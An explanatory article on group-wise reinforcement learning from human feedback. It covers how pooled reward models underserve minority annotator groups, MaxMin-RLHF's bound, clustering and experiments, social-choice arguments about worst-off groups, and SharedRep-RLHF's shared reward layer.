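# Group-wise reinforcement learning from human feedback: separate preference models for groups of users

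## From one reward for everyone to one reward per group

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model or preference model, is trained on these choices to score any response, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. The standard version, single-reward RLHF, pools all annotators' choices and gives each response one score. Group-wise RLHF models preferences separately for several groups of people, such as the residents of a country or users who make similar choices. It then trains either one language model for everybody or one that answers each group differently.

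An early version of the idea appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggested, as a next step, models "conditioned on the preferences of certain groups". They also doubted that the average annotator was always the right target, and wrote that when a text mainly affects a minority, one may want to give that minority's annotators more weight.

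### The three steps

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the later steps and also serves as the reference model.

In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives pairs of one preferred and one rejected response. The team used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y).

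Something has to connect that number to a choice between two responses, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. (This is harmless with one reward model. With several it means that a score of 2 from one group's model and a score of 2 from another's need not stand for the same amount of satisfaction.) Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

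loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model in training now goes by the name of policy, written π, because what counts is the probability it gives to each possible response. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains. The penalty also helps keep responses varied. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the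 example of two replies on which annotators split 51 to 49. A policy that maximises reward alone always gives the reply that the 51 preferred.

The best policy under this objective has a simple closed form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: fix a prompt, require the probabilities to sum to one, set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, and solve. The result is

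π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two possible replies, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). A small β therefore magnifies whatever gap the reward model contains.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula to skip the second step. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

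loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Preference training can also work without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often call both methods "RLHF". The difference matters less for groups than it might seem, because both methods have the same optimal policy and so average users' preferences in the same way.

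### What pooling does

The input of a single reward model does not identify the annotator. Suppose a share p of the comparisons between two replies favours the first, and the model predicts a share q. The average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. If each group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and prefers the first reply with probability p(u), then p is the sum of η(u) · p(u) over all groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write out the general case and derive a lower bound on how badly the resulting policy serves a given group.

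Each group's weight is its share of the data, which may differ from its share of the population. A group that makes up a third of the users but did a twentieth of the labelling gets a weight of a twentieth. This weighting follows from who happened to label what, not from anyone's decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call it a "rather intransparent or flawed" way to aggregate preferences.

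Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A, whose members prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability 0.9, and the other 20% belong to group B, whose members prefer reply 1 with probability 0.1. If everyone labels equally often, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. Separate models would give a gap of ln 9, about 2.20, for group A and −2.20 for group B. The pooled model therefore understates group A's preference and has the wrong sign for group B's.

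With a reference model that gives each reply half the time, a policy trained on the pooled reward gives reply 1 in 74% of cases at a KL weight of 1. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raises the odds to the fifth power, from about 2.85 to one to about 187 to one. The policy then gives reply 1 in 99.5% of cases, and group B almost never gets the reply it prefers. Even if the reference model gave reply 1 only 30% of the time, the trained policy would still give it in 98.8% of cases at this weight.

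The table also shows what would happen if each group had its own reward model and the policy could tell the groups apart. A "match" means the policy's reply is the one a group member would pick in a new comparison.

| Training | Reply 1 to group A | Reply 1 to group B | Match, A | Match, B | Match, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 74% | 74% | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.2 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
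| Separate rewards, β = 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Separate rewards, β = 0.2 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first two rows, lowering β raises the match rate over all users from 62% to 74%, while the rate for group B drops from 31% to 10%. A developer who watches only the average sees an improvement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group but still fits the overall 50-50 split perfectly.

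A KL weight of 0.2 is also higher than is typical in practice, so it exaggerates the majority's preference less. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At 0.1, an 80-20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% in the optimal policy. Training often stops before reaching that optimum, which weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the effect remains because the optimum itself favors the majority too heavily.

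Two things therefore go wrong for group B. The reward model averages the groups' preferences, and the policy then exaggerates that average. The exaggeration would remain even if the reward model captured the pooled preference perfectly, and it can be reduced without dividing users into groups. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety in the policy's output, so that the policy's probabilities match the shares implied by the reward model. On Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, this cut the distance between the probabilities and the shares from 2.23 to 1.57. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one for closeness to the reference model and one for variety.

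Either remedy can return the example to the first row of the table, where the policy gives reply 1 in 74% of cases and reply 2 in 26%. That is right for some purposes, such as reflecting how opinion divides in a population. But the policy chooses between the replies at random, so group A gets reply 2 as often as group B does, and B's members get the reply they prefer only 26% of the time. Improving on this requires some information about who is asking.

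One objection is that disagreement between annotators may not come from differences between groups. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of comparisons, and note that much of it is thought to be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority view is useful because it filters out errors, as a majority vote does. A result from Ouyang and colleagues is consistent with this. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on annotators in the training set to 69.6% on those left out.

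That result is weaker evidence against groups than it looks. OpenAI chose the contractors partly because they agreed with its own researchers, which would have reduced disagreement before the experiment began. Nothing suggests that the five groups were divided by any known difference in taste, so each could have included people with opposing preferences. Most comparisons also had only one annotator because of cost, which makes it hard to see where people disagreed. Researchers have to test each dataset to find out whether it contains groups worth modelling.

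### Between one reward and one per person

Individual, or fully personalised, RLHF avoids averaging preferences across users by giving each person their own reward function, or their own parameters in a shared one. Its main difficulty is that a reward model needs many comparisons, but most users supply few or none, and every new user starts without any.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) argues that a reward model for each user is impractical, that a single model for all users is not optimal, and that clustering users is a compromise between the two. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) argues that individual reward models are unstable when there is little data per person, so methods that first fit these models and then use them to group people rely on poor estimates. Its method pools the feedback within each cluster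 and alternates between improving the clusters' reward models and reassigning users. The clustering experiments had 30 users with 50 items of feedback each.

Using one reward per group still averages preferences within each group. If a fifth of group B disagrees with the rest, the arithmetic above applies to that fifth. Smaller groups reduce this problem but bring back the shortage of data. Wu and Bodhwani note that an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than one by gender alone.

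### What "group" means in other papers

*One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on advertising images at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, uses the phrase "group-wise RLHF" for methods that cluster users and learn a preference model for each cluster. It describes these methods as "a compromise between scalability and personalization". The term is not settled, and a search for it returns many results unrelated to groups of people.

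Even the works that Lu and colleagues cite for it are mixed. In one of them, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the groups consist of a simulated robot's behaviours. A single person says which of two sets of video clips is closer to the desired behaviour. This collects feedback faster (experts gave 86.7% more preferences than with ordinary pairs), but it doesn't concern differences between people.

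"Group-wise" preference optimization can also refer to groups of responses. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trains on sets of responses to one prompt, typically eight good and eight bad, whereas ordinary DPO uses one of each. Lu and colleagues' Group-DPO, with a hyphen, is a different method that uses groups of users.

The most common source of confusion is probably Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a batch of answers sampled for the same prompt. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in the batch. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses both groups of answers and groups of users. It samples answers as GRPO does, but scales their rewards by the running mean and standard deviation for the relevant group of users.

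### Three choices

Anyone who builds a group-wise system has to decide how to form the groups, which parts of the system to keep separate for each group, and whether everyone gets the same policy.

Declared groups are defined by a known attribute such as country, age or profession. They are easy to explain and check, and a new user can join one by answering a question. But the attribute may have little to do with what people prefer. Wu and Bodhwani advise using such labels to define and audit a population, without assuming that a group has one characteristic view. Learned groups, or clusters, are inferred from people's choices. The algorithm in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assigns each person to the cluster whose reward parameters make that person's recorded choices most likely, and fits each cluster's parameters to its members'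 choices.

Clusters may not be clearly separated. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses three, chosen after testing two to six. Their silhouette score is 0.199 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is low enough to mean that they overlap. The paper attributes this to the groups differing more in the style they prefer than in the content.

Lu and colleagues combine the two ways of forming groups. They cluster declared attributes together with product features, so a shopper can belong to one group for smartphones and another for shoes. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), whose approach is called "Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback", one person can belong to several groups at once.

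The most thorough way to separate groups is to give each one its own reward model, trained only on that group's comparisons. The size of the other groups then cannot affect the scores, but each model has less data to learn from. A second option uses fewer parameters by sharing most of the network and giving each group only its own last layer, or output head. A third uses a single network that receives the group as an extra input. Lu and colleagues do this by placing a token describing the group in front of the image and the text. More sharing lets a small group benefit more from a large group's data, but presumably also moves the small group's scores closer to the large group's preferences.

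| Work | Groups | What is separate | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Learned | A reward model per group | One for everyone |
| *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* | Learned | Reward parameters per cluster, on a shared component | One per cluster |
| *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* | Learned | A reward model per cluster | None; the reward models only score responses |
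| Lu and colleagues | Learned, from attributes and product | An input token | One, conditioned on the group |
| *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* | Declared, may overlap | The group as an input to the policy | One, conditioned on the group |

The choice of policy determines how useful the other two are. A group-conditioned policy, or a separate policy for each group, can give A and B different replies, as in the lower half of the earlier table. But both approaches require the user's group to be known when the reply is generated, and sometimes only one answer is possible, as with a public notice or a rule that applies to everyone.

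Separate reward models alone don't protect a minority when everyone shares one policy. Suppose we fit a reward model to each of the two groups in the example and average their rewards, weighted by group size. The reward gap in favor of reply 1 is then 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20, or about 1.32, compared with 1.05 for the pooled model. At a KL weight of 0.2, the policy gives reply 1 in 99.9% of cases, so group B does slightly worse than it did with a single reward. The rule for combining the rewards must also change. Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy for whichever group has the lowest reward.

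## MaxMin-RLHF: reward models for hidden groups, and a policy for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts annotators into groups without knowing in advance who belongs together. It fits a reward model to each group and then trains one policy for everybody. Later methods often extend it or use it as a comparison. The paper also contains a theorem, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, about what a group loses when its preferences are pooled with those of other groups.

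### The lower bound

Take one group, u, and train two policies. One learns from a reward model fitted to that group alone, so it is the best the group could get. The other learns from the pooled reward. Now score both by the group's own objective, which is its average reward minus the KL penalty. The difference is the alignment gap, and Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound for it:

gap for group u ≥ C · [ε · (1 − η(u))]²

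Here η(u) is the group's share of the comparisons, as before, and ε measures how far its preferences lie from those of the others. C is a positive constant that depends on the KL weight, on the features the reward model uses and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any reply. (The published theorem has no square on the bracket, but the steps of the proof produce one. The square makes the bound weaker without changing its direction.)

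In the earlier example, group A prefers reply 1 with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.1, so the distance ε is 0.8. Group B supplies a fifth of the data, so its bracket is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is the difference between the pooled probability of 0.74 and B's own 0.1. For group A the bracket is only 0.16. The rest of the proof turns this error in the choice probabilities into an error in the reward, then into a difference between policies, and finally into lost reward for the group.

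The guaranteed gap grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and shrinks as its share of the data rises. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help.

With more than two groups, ε is less intuitive. It is u's distance from one of the other groups, chosen as a point of comparison, minus the largest distance between that group and any of the rest. If three groups are all equally far apart, ε is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although pooling plainly harms all three. The bound is most useful when one group is unusual and the others resemble each other.

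### What is impossible

The word "impossibility" suggests that MaxMin-RLHF escapes the problem, but it doesn't. The closed form for the best policy, given earlier, implies an exact expression for the gap under any policy π at all:

gap for group u = β · KL(π ‖ π_u)

where π_u is the group's own best policy. The gap is zero only if π and π_u are the same. Two groups with different best policies therefore can't both have a gap of zero under one shared policy, however its developers trained it.

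The table applies this to groups A and B, with a KL weight of 1 and a reference model that gives each reply half the time. "Match" again means the policy's reply is the one a group member would pick.

| Policy | Reply 1 | Gap, A | Gap, B | Match, A | Match, B | Match, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 74% | 0.10 | 1.16 | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
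| Group A's policy for everyone | 90% | 0 | 1.76 | 82% | 18% | 69% |
| Each group's own policy | 90% to A, 10% to B | 0 | 0 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The max-min policy more than halves group B's gap and makes group A's about five times as large. Because the two groups are mirror images, the policy ends up exactly where the reference model started, so neither group benefits from the training.

This is the worst case because the groups disagree about the only two replies available. If a third reply pleased both groups, one policy could keep both gaps small. How well max-min training works therefore depends a good deal on whether such replies exist.

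The theorem also doesn't cover all single reward functions. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that, once the groups' rewards are on a common scale, the max-min policy is also the best policy for a single reward, a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The weights are the ones that make the best achievable result as low as possible. In the example they are one half each, even though group A has four times as many members. Weighting by share of the data fails group B, but a single reward function with equal weights would give the same policy as MaxMin-RLHF.

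Wang and colleagues use this result to avoid most of the reinforcement learning. The max-min policy is proportional to the product of the groups' policies, each raised to the power of that group's weight, so they train one policy per objective and then search only for the weights. With Qwen 2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and three objectives for an assistant, their method performed about as well as MaxMin-RLHF with much less computation.

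### Finding the groups

Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when some labels are hidden, in this case each annotator's group. The developer chooses the number of groups, which is a separate problem, and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

In the assignment step, the algorithm computes how probable each annotator's choices are under each reward model by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices. It then assigns each annotator to the group whose model gives the highest product. In the refitting step, it retrains each reward model with the usual loss on the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it. The algorithm repeats both steps until it converges.

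A small advantage per choice compounds quickly. Suppose one model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.6 and the other gives 0.5. After 10 choices, the product of the first model's probabilities is about 6 times the second's, and after 50 it is about 9,000 times as large. Someone with only two or three recorded choices could easily be assigned to the wrong group.

The assignment is "hard" in that each person belongs entirely to one group. Ordinary expectation-maximization would give each person a probability of belonging to each group, which would handle borderline annotators better. Either version can end with a poor grouping if the starting models are bad, because each step only improves on the one before.

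All of this requires knowing which choices came from the same person. If answers to a comparison are anonymous, a 74-26 split produced by groups A and B looks the same as one from a population in which everybody picks reply 1 with probability 0.74. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that with anonymous either-or choices, no estimator can separate stable differences between people from cases where annotators had no real preference and had to pick something. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes later methods that combine expectation-maximization with DPO to train a policy for each hidden type directly. It also reports an argument that such methods may need richer feedback than pairwise choices.

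### Training for the lowest reward

With the reward models in place, Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy on the max-min objective:

maximise over π: [the lowest average reward of any group under π] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each training step, the algorithm estimates the current policy's average reward under each group's reward model. It picks the group with the lowest average and updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The update uses standard proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. If the update raises that group's average enough, another group may become the lowest, and the next update uses that group's reward instead.

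Comparing averages across reward models is risky because the published algorithm has no step that puts their scores on a common scale. For example, subtracting 2 from every score that group A's model produces changes none of its predictions, but it makes group A's average the lower one throughout training. The "max-min" policy then becomes group A's own policy, which gives reply 1 in 90% of cases, and group B is back to the worst row of the table because of an arbitrary constant.

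Wang and colleagues warn about this problem and propose a correction. For each prompt, they shift each reward so that the best achievable value of its own objective is zero. The worst-off group is then the one furthest below its own best achievable value, which seems much closer to what people would mean by "worst-off".

The shift corrects the zero point of each group's rewards but doesn't change their scale. Suppose members of group B were less consistent and picked reply 1 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. Their reward gap would be smaller, and the corrected max-min policy would give reply 1 in 64% of cases instead of 50%. A group whose members choose less consistently has less influence, whether they care less or just make more mistakes.

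### Film reviews with GPT-2

The first experiment uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated two groups of users without human annotators. The majority group supplied 80% of the comparisons and always preferred the text that a classifier rated more positive, while the minority group supplied 20% and preferred the shorter text.

GPT-2 trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. When trained with MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote text that was both positive and short.

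The experiment is a fair demonstration that pooling can neglect a minority, but its groups aren't in conflict. The majority is nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one text can satisfy both, and this is the kind of difference that a single policy handles best. A pooled model should also get the direction of the minority's preference right, because the shorter of two equally positive texts would win about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of comparisons. That preference comes out weak, whereas in the example of groups A and B the pooled reward had the wrong sign.

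### Simulated annotators with Tulu2-7B

The larger experiment uses Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and three pairs of groups with more sharply opposed wishes. GPT-4 played the annotators, each time with a one-sentence description of what to prefer:

- **P1:** answers that an elementary school student can easily understand (A), or that only a PhD student in the field could understand (B)
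- **P2:** concise answers (A), or very informative ones with all the background (B)
- **P3:** friendly and funny answers (A), or unfriendly ones (B)

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, so each pair had 60 training users. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on P1 and varied the ratio of the two groups. The table gives the model's accuracy in predicting choices.

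| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1, the model is less accurate than a coin toss for the minority. Its accuracy for the minority has already dropped by about 22 points at 2:1, and it falls only another 7 points by 10:1. This makes sense if the groups prefer opposite replies on many pairs. Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score, and on those pairs the larger group's choice gets it as soon as one group outnumbers the other.

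The total column is the unweighted average of the two groups' accuracies, whatever the training ratio. On a test set with the training data's 10:1 mix, overall accuracy would be about 69%, the same as with even groups, so the average would again hide the minority's loss.

The groups are less opposed than their descriptions suggest. At a 1:1 ratio, the single reward model correctly predicts each group's preferences more than two-thirds of the time. It can be right about both groups on the same pair only if they agree on that pair, so if the groups judged similar pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them.

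With two reward models, the clustering algorithm had placed every user in the correct group after the fourth iteration for all three pairs.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's stated preference. A win rate above 50% means the training helped that group. The rows with ratios show policies trained on a single reward.

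| Training | P1 A | P1 B | P2 A | P2 B | P3 A | P3 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50% | 60.00% | 54.50% | 56.00% | 57.78% | 55.56% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00% | 51.97% | 53.73% | 54.00% | 55.85% | 52.62% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78% | 44.00% | 55.55% | 51.72% | 55.56% | 48.89% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81% | 48.00% | 52.14% | 49.40% | 58.06% | 46.67% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11% | 45.08% | 53.96% | 45.98% | 56.00% | 45.00% |

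The gain of over 33% for minority groups reported in the abstract matches the relative rise from 45.08% to 60.00% for group B in P1, the largest of the three gains over a 10:1 policy. The minority gains 15 percentage points over that policy in P1, 10 in P2 and 11 in P3, with no meaningful loss for the majority.

But this isn't a fair comparison. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from users split evenly between the groups, while the 10:1 policy learned from lopsided data, so the difference could come from the method or from the extra minority data. The 1:1 row is the only like-for-like baseline. MaxMin-RLHF beats it in all six columns, by 8 points for group B in P1 and by 1 to 3 points elsewhere, an average of about 3 points.

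If the whole sample were 50 verdicts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, and a lead of 3 points would be weak evidence. The sample may be larger, since 51.97% can't come from 50 single verdicts, but the paper doesn't state its size. Judging the same prompts repeatedly also doesn't make them more representative. Six leads out of six are mildly encouraging, but they aren't independent, because each pair of columns comes from the same policies.

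The experiment's main omission is a MaxMin-RLHF policy trained on 10:1 data, the situation the method is for. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share shrinks. The experiment also lacks a policy trained on the plain average of the two groups' reward models. With evenly matched groups, that policy might do just as well, in which case the benefit would come from the separate reward models and the max-min objective would add little.

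The perfect clustering deserves some scepticism too. All users in a group had the same one-sentence preference, the two groups' preferences were opposites, and the algorithm was given the number of groups. Real people differ within groups, overlap between them and change their minds, so the experiment shows only that the procedure works when groups are uniform and clearly separated. GPT-4 also both supplied the training labels and evaluated the results, so any peculiarity in how it interprets "unfriendly" would shape the trained policies and then raise their scores.

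### Should the worst-off group come first?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the objective with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off individual. Their method applies the rule to groups rather than individuals, so it doesn't protect someone who disagrees with the rest of their own group.

The best-known argument for such a rule comes from John Rawls. He asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, and expected them to guard against ending up at the bottom. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies this idea to AI and suggests that people behind the veil might want advanced systems to benefit the least well off. The economist John Harsanyi used nearly the same thought experiment but expected people to choose the highest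 total welfare.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,508 people in five studies. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups where some positions were much more productive than others. They chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Only some knew their own position when they chose.

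Those who didn't know their position chose to help the disadvantaged more often. In the second study, with 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. When a new position gave them a selfish reason to switch to maximising the harvest, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it with full knowledge. Attitudes to risk explained little of the choice and talk of fairness explained much more, which weakens the common objection that Rawls's rule is only extreme caution.

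Weidinger and colleagues found no significant effect when they replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". They also offered only two options, while some earlier experiments found that people like a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum and as high a total as possible above it. That mixture differs greatly from max-min training, where a tiny gain for the lowest group outweighs any loss to the others that doesn't push them below that group.

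The stakes in the game were also resources that everybody wanted more of and that the researchers could count. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls's principle of favouring the least advantaged covers income, wealth and positions of authority. A low score from a reward model doesn't show that a group lacks any of these, so the "worst-off" group could be rich and powerful people with unusual tastes in prose. In P3 it could be the group that wants unfriendly answers, and the algorithm would give them the same priority as people whose medical questions the model misinterprets.

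In the earlier table, moving from the pooled policy to the max-min policy lowers the share of all users who get the reply they would pick from 62% to 50%. Group B's match rate rises by 19 points and group A's falls by the same amount, but group A is four times as large. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sides with Harsanyi and argues that widely accepted axioms support adding up users' utilities, so that every person counts equally whatever their group. On that view, it is a mistake to ignore group size, as the max-min objective does.

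This is a good argument against max-min training, but it doesn't support standard RLHF. Pooled training doesn't maximise the average of users' rewards either, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this average cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. So a developer who agrees with Harsanyi still has a reason to learn who prefers what, and could keep the groups' reward models and change only the rule for combining them.

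Many rules lie between maximizing the groups' total benefit and maximizing the minimum. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes these two as the ends of a spectrum, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) obtains max-min RLHF as the extreme setting of one adjustable parameter. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) concentrates on Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' benefits instead of adding them. Suppose one policy gives two equally large groups benefits of 9 and 4, and another gives each of them 5. The first has the higher average (6.5 against 5) and the higher product (36 against 25), but the max-min rule selects the second because its lowest benefit is 5 rather than 4.

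Taking the minimum isn't always best, even for the worst-served group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. In one setting, the minimum gave the most even results, with a fairness index of 0.99, but the worst-served group's score was 0.28. Under alpha aggregation, a less strict rule, the index was slightly lower, at 0.97, and the worst-served group's score was slightly higher, at 0.31.

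## SharedRep-RLHF: reward models for very small groups

When each group has its own reward model, a small group's model learns only from that group's data. If a population supplies 100,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 1,000 of them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) showed that MaxMin-RLHF does badly in this situation and proposed that the groups share part of their reward model.

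### How the error depends on group size

Their analysis assumes that rewards are linear. A language model with frozen weights turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), and a group's reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. A separate model for group u therefore has d parameters to learn. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the error in those parameters is, with high probability, at most

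error for group u ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / N(u)]

where N(u) is the number of comparisons from group u, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant. Because of the square root, a group with a hundredth of the data has a bound ten times as large. The bound also covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the group's own comparisons. If members of a small group never had to choose between a funny reply and a serious one, their model's scores for humour are guesswork.

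An inaccurate reward model for the minority can hurt the majority too. If its scores are mostly noise, much of the max-min training may optimize the policy for that noise.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper, in which the majority likes positive text and the minority likes short text, but varied the minority's share from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and came close to the majority's only at about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

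### A shared layer and a few weights per group

The remedy splits the d parameters of each group into a shared part and a small private part:

reward for group u = φ(x, y) · B · w(u)

All groups share B, a matrix with d rows and K columns. Each column gives every response a score for one trait, which might be brevity or cheerfulness. The vector w(u) holds group u's K weights, which are never negative and add to one, so the group's reward is a weighted average of the trait scores. Comparisons from all groups train B, but only group u's comparisons train w(u).

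Suppose one review scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for cheerfulness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. A group that cares only about brevity rates them 0.9 and 0.5, so it prefers the first. A group that gives brevity a weight of 0.3 and cheerfulness a weight of 0.7 rates them 0.41 and 0.71, so it prefers the second. Both groups' choices help the model learn to recognise a short review.

The saving depends on how many groups there are. With 1,000 features, the parameter counts are:

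| Groups and traits | Separate models | Shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 groups, 5 traits | 20,000 | 5,100 |
| 2 groups, 2 traits | 2,000 | 2,004 |
| 2 groups, 16 traits | 2,000 | 16,032 |

In the first row, the algorithm has to estimate only 5 numbers from a small group's own data instead of 1,000. It then trains the policy on the max-min objective as before, but subtracts a penalty for responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward estimates are least reliable.

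For the shared model, Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound of the same form with the total number of comparisons, N, in place of the group's own:

error for group u ≤ C′ · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / N]

This bound can't be right as stated. N(u) has dropped out, so the bound would imply an accurate reward model even for a group that had never compared anything. The proof adds up the errors over all groups' comparisons and then treats every group as having the same error. This supports only a bound on the average error over the whole dataset, in which a 1% minority has only 1% of the weight. The paper's theorem that sharing beats separate models also relies on the incorrect bound.

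The idea behind it is still sound. As a rule of thumb, squared error grows with the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons that inform them. The 20 groups above have 100,000 comparisons in total, 1,000 of them from the smallest group. A separate model for that group has a ratio of 1,000/1,000 = 1. With sharing, the ratio is 5/1,000 for the group's weights plus 5,000/100,000 for the shared matrix, or 0.055 in total.

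That calculation requires the groups to differ in enough ways to reveal all five traits, and two groups can reveal at most two. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, which gives each person their own weights on a shared layer, explicitly assumes that the groups differ enough.

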